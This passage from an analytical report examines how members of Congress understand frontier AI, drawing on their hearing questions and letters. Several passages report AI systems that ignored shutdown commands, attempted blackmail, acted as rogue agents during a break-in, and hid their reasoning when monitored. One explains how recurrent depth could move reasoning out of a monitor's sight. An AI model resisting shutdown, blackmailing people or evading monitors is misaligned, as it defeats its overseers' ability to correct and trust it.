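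Burlison, a Missouri Republican, told a June 2025 hearing that he had been "an in-house custom coder", according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript. That experience was directly useful when he discussed whether agencies should buy software or write their own. He agreed with a witness that they should buy it, and he had a bill to double one federal purchasing threshold to $500,000.

It was less useful for understanding frontier AI. In September 2025 Burlison asked Hammond for recent examples of AI "constantly improving itself", then entered Google's article on AlphaEvolve into the record. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program. Other software runs and scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Google reported that the system had sped up one calculation used in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's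 training time by 1%. Burlison had chosen good evidence, because an AI system had helped make its successors faster to train. However, the saving was only 1% and engineers had to put it into use, so it did not show AI constantly improving itself.

The evidence here for Obernolte and Lieu comes from a bill and an article, which staff may have drafted. Foster and Burlison asked their questions at hearings, though Burlison's was probably prepared.

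### Technical fluency and fear of catastrophe

The five do not agree on how dangerous AI is. Lieu said in July 2026 that he was "still freaked out by AI" and that it had advanced faster than he had thought possible. Obernolte said in 2023 that he often had to explain to colleagues that evil robots with red lasers for eyes were not the main danger. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of him, notes that he calls himself an optimist about AI's effect on work. Beyer also called himself an optimist in 2024, but said there were deeper existential risks to attend to. Burlison expected AI to make workers more productive, as the tractor had done for farmers.

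Scott Perry of Pennsylvania, a retired general, was more alarmed than most other members. At the June 2025 hearing he described tests in which OpenAI's models had ignored shutdown commands and Anthropic's Claude had attempted blackmail. His account was broadly right, although he conflated several experiments and brought in Chinese propaganda in training data, a separate problem. He then asked how anyone could recommend such systems for nuclear security.

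"I do not know which one of you to ask," Perry told the five witnesses. Linda Miller, a specialist in fraud prevention, answered that if agencies carefully rolled out the government's frameworks for responsible AI, they would at least consider such concerns. Perry replied that he did not want the problem merely considered. He wanted to know that the systems were right before anyone gave them the nuclear codes. He had little technical vocabulary, but he understood that having a procedure for considering a risk does not remove it.

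Knowing how a model works helps a member recognise a confused claim, but it doesn't settle how soon much more capable systems will arrive, whether researchers will learn to control them, or how far to trust the companies. Witnesses who knew far more than any member disagreed about these questions too. In 2023 Stuart Russell warned a subcommittee about uncontrollable AGI, and two months later Nvidia's chief scientist told the same subcommittee that it was science fiction.

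A member can be skeptical about killer robots and still be concerned about frontier models. By the end of September 2026, Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation".

### Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 to 2026

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, both lawyers, led the same Judiciary subcommittee through six AI hearings in 2023 and 2024. Their questions show how repeated exposure can improve members' understanding of AI.

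| Date | Blumenthal | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Took Altman's extinction warning to be about jobs in May, but asked about shutting down dangerous systems in July | Asked about manipulated voters, children and who profits |
| 2024 | Asked whether companies rewarded safety or speed | Checked Altman's earlier assurances with a former OpenAI board member |
| 2025 | Asked why chatbots encouraged self-harm | Asked whether companies deliberately kept children engaged |
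| 2026 | Asked OpenAI whether design changes would make its agents harder to monitor | Asked OpenAI who is liable when AI goes rogue |

Blumenthal's questions changed more. By September 2025 he was calling for tests before release and doubting that his and Hawley's earlier liability bill was enough, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). A year later, he wrote to Altman to ask about "recurrent depth" in OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). The term means running the same layers of a model several times before it produces the next word. A model built this way can do more of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read, instead of in written steps that a monitor can check. Blumenthal asked what OpenAI had done to learn whether this would affect oversight and record-keeping.

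Blumenthal also asked about the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks, but OpenAI had reportedly given the investigators data from only one week. He asked whether the investigators had seen the agents' instructions, and the logs of the software that ran them, for the whole period. This was the right question, because an investigator with one week of logs could have missed most of the operation.

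The progress since 2023 is real but smaller than it looks, because the comparison is between a spoken remark and a letter that staff had time to research. The letter is dated six days after Astra's release and its footnotes cite METR's report and posts by safety researchers, so someone in the office was following a technical argument closely. Blumenthal also wrote that Astra showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored, but he recommended his bill on mandatory testing without asking whether such a model would recognise the tests.

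Hawley's letter to Altman has the same date. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Hawley asked 16 questions in the letter and called OpenAI "reckless" for not acting more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. Hawley cited three Anthropic researchers as saying there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads alignment science at the company, according to CyberScoop.

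In 2023 Hawley compared AI with the atom bomb but asked mostly about how companies treated their users. By 2026 he was asking about systems that act without instructions. His remedy at almost every stage was to let injured people sue. He was also still careless with figures. In his September 2025 letter to AI companies, published by his office, he took a figure of more than 70% that surveys had found for teenagers and applied it to all American children.

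Several causes could explain these changes. Russell and Yoshua Bengio had explained loss of control to both senators in July 2023, and the parents' testimony and the break-in then gave the senators real cases. The researchers' public warnings gave Hawley material for his letter in the week he wrote it. Staff probably supplied much of the technical detail in both letters.

The effect of political incentives is harder to assess. IAPP reported that both parties were keeping AI high on the agenda before the November 2026 elections. But neither senator was up for re-election that year, and Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call. It could still win him public support, since nearly 80% of respondents in a Johns Hopkins survey that year wanted guardrails on AI in medical care and therapy. Hawley had also campaigned against large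 technology companies for years before ChatGPT, which may explain why he reached the same conclusion about each new problem.

### Training, committee seat, time and party

Training seems to help members make precise distinctions, such as Foster's between a buyer and a calculation. However, its effect is hard to separate from that of time spent on AI, because all five trained members served on the House AI task force. Members can also seek training because they are already interested in AI, as Beyer did when he enrolled in his degree.

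The task force's twenty-five meetings were evidently not enough to prevent basic mistakes by its members. Darrell Issa said in May 2025 that DeepSeek contained models taken from OpenAI, and Rich McCormick wrongly thought in January 2026 that the administration had lifted its restrictions on chip sales to China. What members did in their own time may have mattered more than the meetings. Dunn, also a member, later asked the best follow-up of the June 2025 hearing on AGI, and he had learned about the blackmail test from a newsletter.

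A committee seat gives a member witnesses, staff and a turn to speak, but it has less effect on which subject they discuss. Hawley questioned AI companies as the senior Republican on a technology subcommittee, then as chair of one on crime, and finally as chair of one on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. A chair's power over witnesses probably matters more than the committee's formal subject. Perry asked a good question in June 2025, but nobody on the panel specialised in controlling AI. Obernolte told Axios (2025) that he wanted the House to create a select committee on AI, which could bring together the right witnesses and the interested members.

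Party explains the least about which members understood AI. Obernolte and Perry are both Republicans, as are Hawley and most of the senators who disagreed with him about regulation. The FRONTIER Act began with three sponsors from each party. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted at the June 2025 hearing that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ten-year moratorium. She read the clause aloud and said she would now vote against the bill. Melanie Stansbury, a New Mexico Democrat, said she agreed with everything Greene had said about the moratorium the day before.

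Party did affect what members talked about. Many Democrats at that hearing used their time to attack Elon Musk and his cost-cutting team, DOGE. Suhas Subramanyam had been a technology adviser in the Obama White House, but he spent his five minutes mainly on DOGE's dismissal of government technologists. He argued reasonably that agencies need such people to use AI safely, but his turn revealed little about how well he understood frontier models.

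Of the four explanations, sustained attention fits these cases best, though training also helps. Blumenthal is the strongest example because he had no technical background, yet his questions improved over several years. But a handful of members is too few to show which explanation is right, especially since the same people tend to have the training, the committee seats and the interest.

### Who speaks at AI hearings

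Members who speak at AI hearings are not a representative sample of the 535 senators and representatives, because some, like Burlison, seek the subject out. Six of the subcommittee's ten members attended the September 2025 hearing where he quoted Good, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley and had asked about AI at other hearings, was absent, so absence does not mean a member knows nothing about AI.

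High attendance can also be a misleading sign of interest in AI. The official record of the June 2025 hearing lists 42 committee members as present. Nancy Mace, who was chairing, thanked the Democrats for turning out in great number and for their interest in the topic. Minutes later, the Democrats tried to force a vote on a subpoena for Musk, which is probably why many of them had come.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10% of all members understand frontier AI well, and they are three times as likely as their colleagues to speak at a hearing on it:

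share of speakers who understand = (3 × 0.1) / (3 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 25%

Anyone judging Congress by its AI hearings would then think it two and a half times as well informed as it is.

Hearings could also understate members' understanding, because some members learn in private. The Next Web reported, for example, that Bernie Sanders planned an hour-long private briefing for senators in September 2026. If members who learned this way felt less need to ask questions in public, and were half as likely as their colleagues to speak, only about 5% of the speakers would understand the subject.
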